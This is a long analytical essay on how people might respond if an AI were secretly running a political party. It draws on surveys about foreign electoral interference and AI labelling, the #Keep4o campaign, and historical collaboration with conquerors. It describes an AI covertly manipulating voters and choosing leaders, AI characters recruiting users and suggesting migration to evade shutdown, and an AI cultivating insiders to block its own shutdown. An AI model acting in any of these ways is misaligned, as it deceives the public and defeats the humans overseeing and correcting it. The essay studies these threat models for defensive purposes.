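The political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks studied how Americans react to news of foreign interference in elections in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020). They had reported their main figures, from a survey of 2,948 adults in March and April 2018, in a newspaper article, *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (2019).

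Participants read about an imaginary 2024 presidential election won by a candidate whom China, Pakistan or Turkey had favoured. In the mildest version, the foreign government said publicly that it hoped the candidate would win. In a stronger version, it also said it would rethink its economic and military relations with the United States if the opponent won. In the strongest, its agents gave the candidate's campaign $50 million, spread embarrassing lies or truths about the opponent, or hacked into voting machines to change the count. A control group read that the country had stayed out of the election. The article's online appendix gives the wording of each version.

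Only 5 percent of the control group disapproved of the country's behaviour. Each kind of intervention raised that figure:

| What the foreign country did | Rise in disapproval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 |
| Endorsed a candidate and made a threat | 52 |
| Spread damaging but true information | 75 |
| Spread lies | 81 |
| Hacked into voting machines | 85 |
| Gave money | 86 |

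Disapproval was only 6 points higher when the foreign agents lied about the opponent than when they told the truth. So people objected mostly to foreign agents working on the election at all, rather than to the lies. If people feel the same way about AI, the reform party can't keep its supporters by showing that everything the AI wrote was accurate.

About 91 percent of participants disapproved when the country gave money. If half of the participants supported the winner, at least 82 percent of those supporters disapproved of help their own candidate had received. This near-consensus supports the optimists.

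But Tomz and Weeks also found a *partisan double standard*, in which people condemned outside help to their opponents more harshly than the same help to their own side. Among Democrats, disapproval rose by 53 points when a foreign country endorsed the Republican and by 26 points when it endorsed the Democrat. For threats, the figures were 71 and 38 points. Republicans reacted in much the same way, and the double standard persisted even for money, false information and hacking.

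The gap was wider in views of whether the election was sound. Democrats' trust in the result and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points when a foreign country used endorsements or threats to help the Republican. Both barely moved when it did the same for the Democrat, and Republicans again showed a similar pattern. The researchers also randomized the winner in the control group, so they could separate the effect of the interference from the disappointment of losing.

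A leak about the reform party could split the country in the same way. The party's opponents would say the AI had stolen the election and demand a new one. Its supporters would agree that the AI shouldn't have been involved, but they would insist that the voters had made their choice and see no need for another election.

Participants in this experiment were judging a foreign country. Nothing in the story suggested that the winning candidate had asked for help or known about it, so a supporter could condemn China and keep backing the candidate with a clear conscience. By contrast, some of the reform party's ministers knew who was giving them instructions.

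### When the candidate asks for the help

In *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help to Win an Election?* (2025), Tomz and Weeks describe later experiments in which the candidate was clearly at fault. In a nationally representative 2023 survey, American adults read about a presidential candidate who asked a foreign country for an endorsement, for political advertisements or for an investigation into the opponent. Sometimes the candidate promised a favour in return, such as a trade deal.

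In the plainest version, nobody disputed what had happened and no politician commented on it. Even then, 73 percent of Democratic voters and 76 percent of Republican voters preferred their own party's candidate.

Some of the other 27 and 24 percent would not have preferred their party's candidate anyway, so fewer people than that left because of the request. Tomz and Weeks call these defectors a small group, though possibly large enough to swing an election.

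People can disapprove strongly of something and still vote for the person who did it. In October 2019, Donald Trump faced an impeachment inquiry over his dealings with Ukraine. Political Wire's *Americans Overwhelmingly Reject Foreign Help in Elections* (2019) reported a poll in which 81 percent of Americans, and the same share of Republicans, said it was not right for candidates to ask foreign governments for help winning. The poll and the experiment were four years apart and had different participants. But if both figures held for the same Republicans, at least 57 percent of them would think the request wrong and prefer the candidate anyway. We therefore can't infer from polls showing widespread fear of AI how many people would leave a party over it.

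Voters from the opposing party added little to the punishment, because most of them would never have voted for the candidate. The lost votes came from moderates and from members of the candidate's own party who found the request offensive enough to withdraw their support. These voters came to see the candidate as less ethical, less competent and further from their own views on policy.

The change in perceived policy views is surprising, because a request for foreign advertisements has no bearing on a candidate's position on schools or taxes. Perhaps the request made people wonder whose interests the candidate would serve in office. A leak about an AI could raise that doubt more strongly. The reform party's voters thought they knew what their leaders wanted, and they would now have to ask why the AI had picked them.

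Voters also punished candidates less for approaching an ally such as Canada than for approaching China or Russia, and less when the candidates promised nothing in return. They were also more lenient when party leaders defended the request or cast doubt on whether it had happened, even though the other party answered back. The reform party's ministers could try both defences, although it is hard to deny something happened while arguing that there was nothing wrong with it. They could also shift attention to who stole the records. Political Wire quotes the journalist James Hohmann, who noted that Trump's defenders in Congress complained about the impeachment process more than they defended his conduct.

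### Does a message lose its force once people know an AI wrote it?

Some supporters joined the reform party because its arguments convinced them. If those arguments no longer convinced them once they learned an AI had written them, the party would lose these supporters even if they weren't angry. Several experiments have tested whether messages are less persuasive when labelled as the work of an AI.

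In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

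The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the AI label made no significant difference. Support rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, and the gap between the AI label and no label was a tenth of a point. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so they had not simply ignored it. The label was also new information for many of them, since only 31 percent of people who saw no label thought an AI was the author. Older people, however, responded somewhat less well to the AI label than to the human one.

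Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that few people had strong views about. Nobody in the experiment had joined a movement, given money to it or defended it to their relatives. The experiment shows that an argument can still persuade people who know an AI wrote it, which is evidence against the optimists' view, but it can't show whether people would stay loyal to a party after learning that an AI was behind it.

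Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a design a little closer to a leak, because the label came at the end of the text. They gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning more about the policy, but their support for it did not change significantly.

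So people may trust a text less and still agree with it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for a chatbot that flatters its users. The 2,610 participants saw either no label or one of three labels, the simplest of which read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

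A different kind of disclosure did reduce it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group got no disclosure, another saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw the same notice and read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to change their minds and to hide that it was trying to.

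The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points among participants who saw no disclosure, 13.1 points among those who saw only the AI notice, and 6.3 points among those who read the instructions. Reading the instructions also made participants find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it, while the AI notice alone did neither.

The notice could have had little effect, because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including the one without a notice, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The reform party's voters would be much more surprised to learn this. But comparing the two disclosures suggests that a hidden purpose bothers people more than a machine author does. The researchers revealed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so nobody knows which of them caused the effect.

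The leaked records don't show the AI's ultimate goal, so investigators should look for evidence of it. The party would probably lose more supporters over a single document in which the AI planned to make elections meaningless than over ten thousand pages proving that the AI wrote the speeches.

Even so, half of the persuasive effect survived among people who had read the chatbot's instructions before they started. The reform party's supporters, by contrast, would get the news eighteen months after the election, when they had already made up their minds. Anger also stayed close to the bottom of the scale in all three groups, which suggests that disclosure might not lead to protests. However, a chat about one policy is a much smaller matter than being governed by an AI.

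### Do voters punish a party for using AI deceptively?

Voters could keep their views on housing and still turn against the party that deceived them. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) tested this in three studies with more than 7,600 Americans.

In the first study, 1,199 people each judged some of fifteen ways campaigns use AI. Fake grassroots activity on social media worried 76 percent of those asked about it, and using AI to write campaign material worried 63 percent. Only 50 percent worried about using it to decide where to spend campaign resources. A human campaign was in charge in all fifteen uses. None involved an AI choosing a party's leaders, which would probably have worried people more.

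The third study is the most relevant. The researchers recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents, and told some about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party's deception were more likely to see a violation of campaign norms, but they didn't like their party any less than the control group did. Independents and supporters of the other party didn't rate the party they read about any lower either.

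People seem to have blamed AI for the deceptive campaigning more than the party that used it. In the second study, 38 percent of people who had read about deceptive campaign uses agreed that the development and use of powerful AI "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being", compared with 29 percent of the control group. In the third study, Democrats became more supportive of such a ban even when their own party had used AI deceptively.

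Participants read only short descriptions, and Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that weeks of news coverage and arguments with friends could have a larger effect. The researchers also measured feelings about entire parties. Americans have known the Democrats and Republicans all their lives, so a paragraph about a few candidates was unlikely to change those feelings much.

Organisations without loyal supporters fare worse. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to each name an issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign on that issue that wanted to talk to people like them, through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaign wanted either to exchange information or to change people's minds.

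Participants found the AI version less acceptable, by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale in both countries. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it, by 0.55 points in the United States and 0.48 in Britain. An openly persuasive aim did less damage to the organisation's reputation, lowering it by 0.38 and 0.40 points. The description openly mentioned the chatbot, so deception can't explain the penalty. This is good evidence that people object to a machine doing political work even when its use is disclosed.

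But the campaign in this experiment always took the opposite side from the participant, so the experiment can't show how people would judge a chatbot that worked for their own side. Part of the AI penalty may be ordinary dislike of opponents, since in the United States it was smaller among people with warmer feelings towards those who disagreed with them. In both countries, people who saw AI as risky penalised the organisation more.

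Hiding the AI probably makes supporters react worse when they find out. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), participants who ranked sources of online comments put humans first, mixtures of human and AI in the middle, AI alone near the bottom, and comments with no stated source last. Leaving out a label is milder than lying about who runs a government, so the reform party could expect a stronger reaction. Being open about the AI from the start would have been safer, if voters had accepted it then.

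### Is an AI more like Canada or like China?

Tomz and Weeks measured loyalty when the help came from foreign governments. An AI differs from a foreign government in ways that could make voters more or less forgiving.

Voters usually have some idea of what a foreign state wants. China competes with the United States for trade and military power, so an American can guess what it wants from a friendly president, but nobody can name the interests of the reform party's AI. Supporters who think of it as a clever adviser with no country, family or money may see it as neutral, and then they would have even less reason to leave than if Canada had helped. Others may think the AI is worse than China, because even the Chinese government consists of people who need food and clean air, whereas an AI might want anything. Worried people are more likely to take the second view, but the ministers will promote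 the first, and they have experience persuading these voters.

The law probably helps the party keep its supporters. Voters have long known that foreign governments are not supposed to meddle in elections, and many countries forbid foreign donations. There is no equally familiar rule against an AI running a party, so a supporter can reasonably say that the leaders did something odd but not forbidden.

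The extent of the AI's role should make supporters more likely to leave. The candidates in the experiments on foreign help were ordinary politicians who got some assistance, and a voter could imagine them without it. But the AI chose the reform party's leaders, strategy and messages, so it is unclear what would be left of the party without it. Disapproval of foreign countries rose as they did more, and few of them could have done as much as the AI did.

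Supporters of the reform party may also find it easier to leave. An American who abandons a Democratic candidate usually has to help a Republican, which many Democrats would find worse than foreign advertisements. The reform party is new, so most of its voters supported someone else, or nobody, a few years ago. If the country has several parties, they may find another that promises cheaper housing.

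But the imaginary candidates had not yet governed, whereas a family that owes its cheaper flat to the reform party has something to lose if the government falls. People who have spent eighteen months defending the party to sceptical friends would also have to admit they were wrong.

The most important of these differences seems to be that the party is new. The loyalty of 73 to 76 percent of American partisans rests on identities that many of them have held for decades, and the reform party has not had time to build such identities. Its supporters would probably be less loyal, at least in the first weeks. None of the experiments involved a new party, so this is a judgement rather than a finding.

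### Who would leave the reform party?

Moderates who voted for the party without feeling that they belonged to it are the most likely to leave. People who already feared AI would probably leave too, as would some who had trusted a particular minister and now felt deceived. Opponents would be the angriest, but they already don't support the party.

The party might stay in office even if it lost many of these voters. If a quarter of its voters left, its share of the vote would fall from 50 to 37.5 percent. It could still come first if the remaining votes were split among several opposition parties, and some electoral systems would then give it most of the seats.

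Those who stay would not need to believe anything absurd. They could say that the flats are just as cheap whoever thought of the policy, and the labelling experiments suggest that many people would sincerely find the policy as convincing as before. They could say that every party uses AI now and that the opposition would have done the same. Many of them would have been furious if the opposition had done it, but few people notice their own double standards. The ministers' denials would help those who preferred to wait for an inquiry. (Some may also be attached to the AI itself, which is a different kind of loyalty.)

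Other supporters may want to get rid of the AI but keep the party. Jungherr and colleagues' results make this look quite likely, since deceptive campaigning made their participants think worse of AI in general but not of the party responsible. This would also help the optimists, who want to stop the AI from ruling and could do so without persuading any supporter to vote for somebody else. Millions of loyal voters might back a demand to switch the AI off, as long as nobody tied it to a demand for the government's resignation.

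The ministers in charge of switching off the AI would owe their positions to it and may not know how to win an election without it, so they would be tempted to announce a shutdown and keep taking its advice in private. Supporters who had already forgiven the party would be the least inclined to check. An outside body would have to confirm the shutdown, and loyal supporters would have to insist on that check, because the government could dismiss the same demand from the opposition as an attack.

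Withdrawing support is much easier than resisting, but it could still help the unions and the employers in the two-group model. A sudden fall in the polls would show each group that the other's members were having doubts too. The first polls after the leak would therefore matter a great deal, but the reform party's appointee runs the public broadcaster that would report them.

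## Who would side with the AI knowingly?

Most people who stayed with the reform party after the leak would be making excuses for the AI or doubting the reports about it. A smaller group might accept that an AI had run the party and want it to carry on. They could have four motives:

- affection: they like the AI, or think of it as a friend
- conviction: they believe it deserves rights, or deserves to rule
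- material interest: they owe it a job, a contract or a cheap flat
- enmity: they prefer it to their human opponents

One person can have several of these reasons for siding with the AI, and what would change their mind depends on the reason. Another party can promise a cheap flat to someone who wants one, but it can't promise a replacement to someone who sees the AI as a friend.

After the leak, supporters would know that an AI was in charge but not what it ultimately wanted. Supporting an AI after learning that it planned to kill or enslave people would be much stranger, and there is much less evidence about whether anyone would do so.

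### Would anyone help an AI with openly hostile aims?

One argument is that some people would knowingly betray humanity to help an AI take over, either because they shared its goal or because they were loyal to it whatever its goal was. People who discuss AI takeovers often assume instead that humans who had been tricked or pressured into helping an AI would stop once they understood its purpose. In a deliberately silly example, an AI seizes the world's nuclear weapons to force everyone to make paper clips. A few people support it because they love paper clips, or because they think world peace justifies the takeover. Others see no point in the paper clips but would do anything for a companion that has comforted them since childhood.

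A few people knowingly siding with the AI could be enough. An AI that talked to billions of people could look for those who were devoted to it and had something it needed, such as the authority to block a shutdown. Safeguards that depend on a person's approval don't work if that person wants the AI to win.

One objection is that nobody knows how many such people exist. Millions of people enjoy talking to AI companions, but that is little evidence of how many would help one seize nuclear weapons. Someone who loves an AI for its kindness might stop loving it on learning that it planned a massacre. They might also refuse to believe the news and keep helping the AI, but better evidence could persuade them to stop. Money would motivate people only if they expected to live long enough to spend it.

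These objections make mass treason unlikely, but they do less to rule out treason by a few people with access. Suppose one person in 100,000 would knowingly help a hostile AI, and 1,000 people have enough access to help it significantly. If those 1,000 are no more or less likely to help it than anyone else, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them would. But an AI that can influence who gets access could raise that chance a great deal, and the reform party's AI selected the party's leaders.

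### The campaign to save GPT-4o

People have already organised to keep a system they knew was an AI. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since its release in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the menu. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored it for paying customers. "ok, we hear you all on 4o", he wrote on Reddit, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

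Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27 percent expressed what Lai calls *relational attachment*, in which people treat the AI as a companion. About 13 percent expressed *instrumental dependency*, in which people have built their work around it, and 6 percent expressed both. Some users had named their companions and believed that these companions could exist only on this model. One of them wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

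Lai also suspected that losing a choice had helped turn private grief and annoyance into collective protest. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 percent also demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with 15 percent of other posts. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. Of the 31 posts that used the strongest words, such as "forced" or "imposed", just over half demanded rights.

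This doesn't prove that losing the choice caused the protest, because people who write that a company has forced something on them are already close to talking about rights. But the explanation is plausible, and it would matter to the reform party because people who feel nothing for an AI can still defend a right to choose it. If a court ordered the party to switch off its AI, ministers could tell voters that judges were overruling their choice, which might appeal to many of them.

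*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign for longer, covering 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts and has so far only partly checked the results. In 46 percent of the posts with a clear demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 12 percent made broader claims about rights, welfare or moral status, and some of those were about the rights of humans. Some users therefore believed that the AI itself deserved something, but this was far from the main theme.

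The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was about 100,000 people. The petition *Save GPT-4o* called the figure skewed because ChatGPT had been switching people to other models automatically. The #keep4o movement described itself as a "global coalition" of users and developers in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Supporters sent thousands of messages to a live podcast on which Altman was a guest, and some tried to build copies of the model at home.

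OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o anyway. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that thirty-odd people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February with several hundred paper cranes. By October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, while one asking OpenAI to publish the model for anyone to run had 472.

The numbers were small from the start, with Lai's posts coming from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Both researchers could see only people who had chosen to post. The campaigners won in August 2025, when other ChatGPT users were also complaining about GPT-5, but lost in February, when OpenAI could say that nearly everyone had moved on. This suggests that their influence depended on less devoted customers sharing their complaint.

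By February they also had reason to think that GPT-4o might be dangerous. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. These were only allegations, and people the model had helped could reasonably trust their own experience. The reform party's supporters might do the same if they heard that its AI had harmed strangers.

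### Did GPT-4o organise its own defence?

There is no sign that GPT-4o planned the campaign. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports an argument that it didn't need to, because OpenAI had trained it to give answers people liked, and people grew attached to it and fought to keep it. From the outside, it looked as though the model was defending itself through its users, even if it didn't intend to.

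*The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes something closer to recruitment. Drawing on hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, it reports that AI characters persuaded users to promote the characters' apparent interests. Most cases began with GPT-4o. Users posted AI-written manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and spread prompts designed to call up similar characters in other people's chats. Sometimes the AI also suggested moving the character to another company's model, which would let it survive a shutdown.

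The author looked for striking cases and doesn't estimate how common they are. It is also hard to tell how much of this the users wanted to do anyway. Some may have thought they were helping a fellow being in trouble, which would be misguided kindness if the AI felt nothing. These were Reddit users, and there is no evidence that the same thing drove the #Keep4o campaign on X. But the cases suggest that an AI can get people to campaign for it without a central plan, and an AI with a plan could presumably do better.

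The campaign to keep GPT-4o available shows that affection and habit can lead people to organise for something they know is an AI. But GPT-4o held no political office, and keeping it available would have had no downside for most people, so the campaign doesn't show that people would organise for an AI that threatened their neighbours.

It also suggests a way to make such supporters less determined. QbitAI notes that over fourteen months, the campaigners' demands shrank from bringing GPT-4o back to not deleting it. Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to preserve every model it had released for as long as the company existed. Opponents of the reform party could likewise offer to store its AI, switched off, instead of destroying it. That might satisfy some people who love the AI, but it would not sway supporters who want the flats or fear the opposition.

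### Why did Tlaxcala join Cortés?

History offers better evidence about enmity, because conquerors have often found local allies who could see perfectly well that they were foreigners.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Mexica ruled the Aztec Empire, which had several million people, from their capital, Tenochtitlan. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) gives estimates of about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors in Cortés's army for the final assault on the capital in May 1521. Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of that army.

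Many of the others came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had surrounded but never conquered. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he first arrived, then became his allies. In the summer of 1520, the Mexica drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, and he retreated to Tlaxcala, where the Tlaxcalans could probably have finished him off. According to Spanish accounts, the Mexica sent envoys to propose an alliance against the foreigners, and at least one Tlaxcalan commander was in favour. Tlaxcala's rulers rejected the proposal.

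This was an offer of the kind of unity that optimists expect, and it failed even though everyone knew who the outsiders were. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall explains that native people identified with their own city-states, many of which had old quarrels with their neighbours, rather than as "Indians" with a common interest against Europeans. The Tlaxcalans saw the Mexica as a familiar enemy and Cortés as a useful newcomer. Restall counts this disunity, along with epidemic disease and steel weapons, among the main reasons for the Spanish victory.

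The Tlaxcalans also had material reasons to side with Cortés, since they could hope for plunder and an end to the Mexica blockade. They did receive better treatment than other native peoples under Spanish rule, but the Spanish later broke treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region. The allies knew that Cortés was foreign but not what his arrival would lead to, and the reform party's supporters would be in much the same position.

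Kokotajlo himself draws the comparison with AI, suggesting that we imagine a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers", at the end of which the advisers have somehow become the real rulers. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process of "offering a better Schelling point than rival claimants to the throne". (A Schelling point is an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too.) Each victory brings new allies for the next one. An outsider can therefore become someone people rally around, as Cortés did for those who wanted to bring down the Mexica.

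The comparison has several weaknesses. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease explained most of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in the Portuguese conquests around the Indian Ocean, where Afonso de Albuquerque also depended on local allies. But in Mexico, smallpox killed many people on all sides and threw politics into chaos, so the alliances there formed in unusual conditions. Gardiner also warns, in *The Aztec Empire*, that Spanish authors recast their conquest as a just war, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how much their allies hated the Mexica.

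The biggest difference is that the Spanish were human. They wanted gold, land and converts, which the Tlaxcalans could bargain over. People today also have a word for humanity and some sense of belonging to it, which the peoples of Mexico had no reason to develop before 1519. Both differences should make an alliance with an AI harder to justify. But the Tlaxcalans chose their ally mainly by whom they feared most, and a modern voter can feel part of humanity and still fear the other party more than a machine.

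Manco Inca was a proxy who changed his mind during the conquest of Peru. Francisco Pizarro and his men ruled the Inca Empire through him and other puppets, but he escaped and led a rebellion. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital, and his followers drifted away. A minister who turned against the reform party's AI after eighteen months could have the same trouble.

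### Why did French nationalists work with Germany?

The people of France in 1940, unlike those of Mexico, had a common nation to betray, and they had fought Germany twice within living memory. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) uses the French case to test the common belief that nationalism makes people resist foreign occupiers.

After Germany defeated France in June 1940, Marshal Philippe Pétain's government at Vichy chose to collaborate, although it could have continued the war from the colonies. Much of the French elite supported this, and most of the public went along. Kocher and colleagues argue that nationalism can't explain who collaborated and who resisted, because both groups were nationalists. They attribute the split to domestic politics and the course of the war. Right-wing nationalists expected Germany to win and saw a chance to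 crush the French left, which they thought was ruining the country. This gave people on the left strong reasons to resist.

If that is right, a strong feeling of belonging to humanity might not determine what people do about an AI either. Two voters who both care deeply about humanity's future could disagree about whether the AI or the opposition was the greater danger to it. The reform party's ministers would encourage that disagreement. They would only need their supporters to think that removing the AI would put worse people in power, even if none of them liked the AI.

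France is a single case, and Vichy's leaders made their choice after a crushing military defeat. A voter in the reform party's country wouldn't be living under a foreign army, so fear would explain less of any collaboration there. French opinion also changed, with resistance growing as Germany began to lose the war and, from 1943, as Vichy conscripted young men for labour in Germany. Hatred of domestic opponents may hold a coalition together while its outside partner looks strong and asks for little, but members may not stay loyal once that partner looks weaker or demands more.

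### Does foreign rule provoke resistance?

The political scientist Robert Pape reached conclusions that better support the optimists. For *Dying to Win* (2005), he collected 315 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2003 and found that nearly all belonged to organised campaigns. He argues that these campaigns mostly shared a demand that a democratic state withdraw its forces from land the attackers considered their homeland. In his account, suicide attacks are more likely when the occupiers have a different religion, because people then fear that foreigners will remake their whole society, and they see compromise as betrayal.

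An AI is more alien to any human community than one religion is to another. If people resist outsiders more fiercely the more alien they seem, rule by an AI should provoke very fierce resistance, including from people with little hope of winning. These people matter in the two-group model because their resistance threshold is close to zero, so they would act first. Other opponents of the AI could then see that they weren't alone.

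The main criticism of Pape, made by Ashworth, Clinton, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2008) in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, is that he *selected on the dependent variable*, meaning that he studied cases in which suicide attacks had happened. Such cases can show how many campaigns took place under occupation, but not how many occupations led to a campaign. Nine campaigns in ten could involve an occupation even if only one occupation in a hundred led to a campaign. Pape replied that his book also compares occupations with and without suicide attacks. That answers part of the criticism, but the 315 attacks alone can't show how likely resistance is.

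Even if Pape is entirely right, a suicide campaign needs only a few hundred committed people, so it can happen in a country where many others work for the occupier or keep quiet. In Mexico, Tlaxcala joined Cortés even though the religious divide between them was as wide as any in Pape's data. Occupying soldiers are also easy to recognise as outsiders, but the reform party's voters would see only ministers who grew up in the same towns as them.

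So alien rule can produce fierce resistance and willing collaborators in the same country. The French and Mexican cases suggest that people are more likely to collaborate when they already fear a domestic enemy more than the outsider, which would make a polarised country more vulnerable. The AI's opponents can therefore weaken this motive by making it safe for the party's supporters to abandon it, for instance by promising that the next government won't prosecute ordinary members or take back the flats.

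### How many defectors does it take?

How many people must side with the AI to break a common front depends on how many people resistance needs. If every major group has to take part, one group's defection is enough. If a strike by a fifth of the workforce could bring down the government, nearly four-fifths of workers could side with the AI and still lose.

A slightly larger version of the two-group model covers the cases in between. Suppose a country has ten important groups and the government falls if at least seven resist together. Some groups openly side with the AI. Each of the rest has an 80 percent chance of joining the resistance, independently of the others, and a group that stays at home gets the same payoff whatever happens. A group deciding whether to resist therefore needs at least six of the other nine to join it.

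| Groups that side with the AI | Chance that at least six others resist |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 0% |

If four of the ten groups defect, a revolt cannot succeed, but two defections can be enough to stop one that the other eight groups could have won. In the earlier model, a group that lived fairly well under the government (*a* = 6) had a resistance threshold of 71 percent. Two defections lower the chance of success to 58 percent, so these comfortable groups don't resist. Groups with a threshold of 43 percent would still have resisted at 58 percent, but they may give up too once they see the comfortable groups drop out.

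Those two groups don't have to make up a fifth of the population. The army and the workers who run the electricity grid might be 1 or 2 percent of it, yet a government that keeps their support is much harder to remove than one that keeps the support of two million scattered admirers.

Organisation also matters. Tlaxcala's rulers could commit tens of thousands of warriors with one decision, and everyone nearby could see which side they had taken. The people who signed the petition for GPT-4o had no such leaders and nothing to withhold except their subscriptions. If a large trade union declared for the reform party's AI, employers would immediately think resistance less likely to succeed. A million people who supported the AI privately would have much less effect.

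Individuals with the right job can matter even more. If switching off the AI requires three officials to agree, one can stop it by refusing, whether from love of the AI, hope of a promised fortune or hatred of the opposition. If any one of the three could switch it off, a single traitor would be harmless. One official could then also shut down an honest system by mistake or out of spite, but that risk may be worth taking, provided that at least one of the three was chosen without the AI's influence.

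## Would people accept rule by an AI that governed well?

Some voters might want to keep the reform party's AI because rents have fallen and trials have got quicker, and they conclude that the country is being run competently. These voters aren't fond of the AI, don't owe their flats to it and don't fear the opposition.

Political scientists call this kind of acceptance *output legitimacy*, meaning that people accept an authority because its results are good, regardless of who holds it or how they got it. The idea goes back to Fritz Scharpf, whose *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguished government by the people, which is legitimate because it follows citizens' choices, from government for the people, which is legitimate because it solves their problems. For example, few countries elect their central bankers, but most people put up with that as long as prices stay stable.

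Scharpf thought government for the people requires both good results and institutions that stop those in power from abusing it. A party that makes housing cheaper while taking over the electoral commission meets only the first requirement, but voters notice the cheaper housing before the takeover.

### Why did Genoa hire a foreign ruler?

The sociologist Michael Hechter applies similar reasoning to foreigners in *Alien Rule* (2013). He argues that people can come to accept foreign rulers who govern effectively and fairly, contrary to the common assumption that nations resent such rulers simply for being foreign. By effective he means that the economy grows and people get the public services they want, and by fair, that the rulers follow just procedures.

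Medieval Genoa is one of his cases. In the 1190s, after years of fighting between its leading clans, the city began hiring a *podestà*, a nobleman from elsewhere who governed for a year. He brought his own judges and soldiers, and the rules kept him from forming ties with local families. Each clan had feared that a rival would capture the government, so a man with no relatives in Genoa was the safest choice for all of them. The city used the system on and off for decades and became calmer and richer as a result.

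The clans accepted the podestà because he was an outsider, which is a problem for the optimists. The reform party's ministers could argue that their AI is an outsider too, with no relatives seeking government contracts.

One objection is that the podestà was closer to a hired manager than a ruler. The Genoese had invited him and knew who he was. They examined his conduct before he could leave, and he had too few soldiers to hold the city against the clans. The reform party's voters, by contrast, would discover after the leak an outsider they had never hired, whose term had no end date.

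Hechter also discusses harder cases, including Japan's uninvited rule over Taiwan and Korea. But an occupied people may obey because they approve of their rulers or because they fear the occupying army, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

### Surveys that suggest people are open to it

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, regularly surveys people around the world about AI. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The organisation has published several other figures that seem not to match this one:

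- 55 percent trust AI chatbots, according to the same summary
- 50 percent trust their own chatbot to act in their best interest, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*
- 38 percent trust AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, according to the same article

Most of the differences come from the questions. The 58 percent figure compares trust in chatbots with trust in politicians, so it can include people who have little trust in chatbots and even less in politicians. The 50 and 55 percent figures measure trust in chatbots alone. They differ partly because the 50 percent pools three rounds from March to August 2025, while the 55 percent comes from a review of the whole year.

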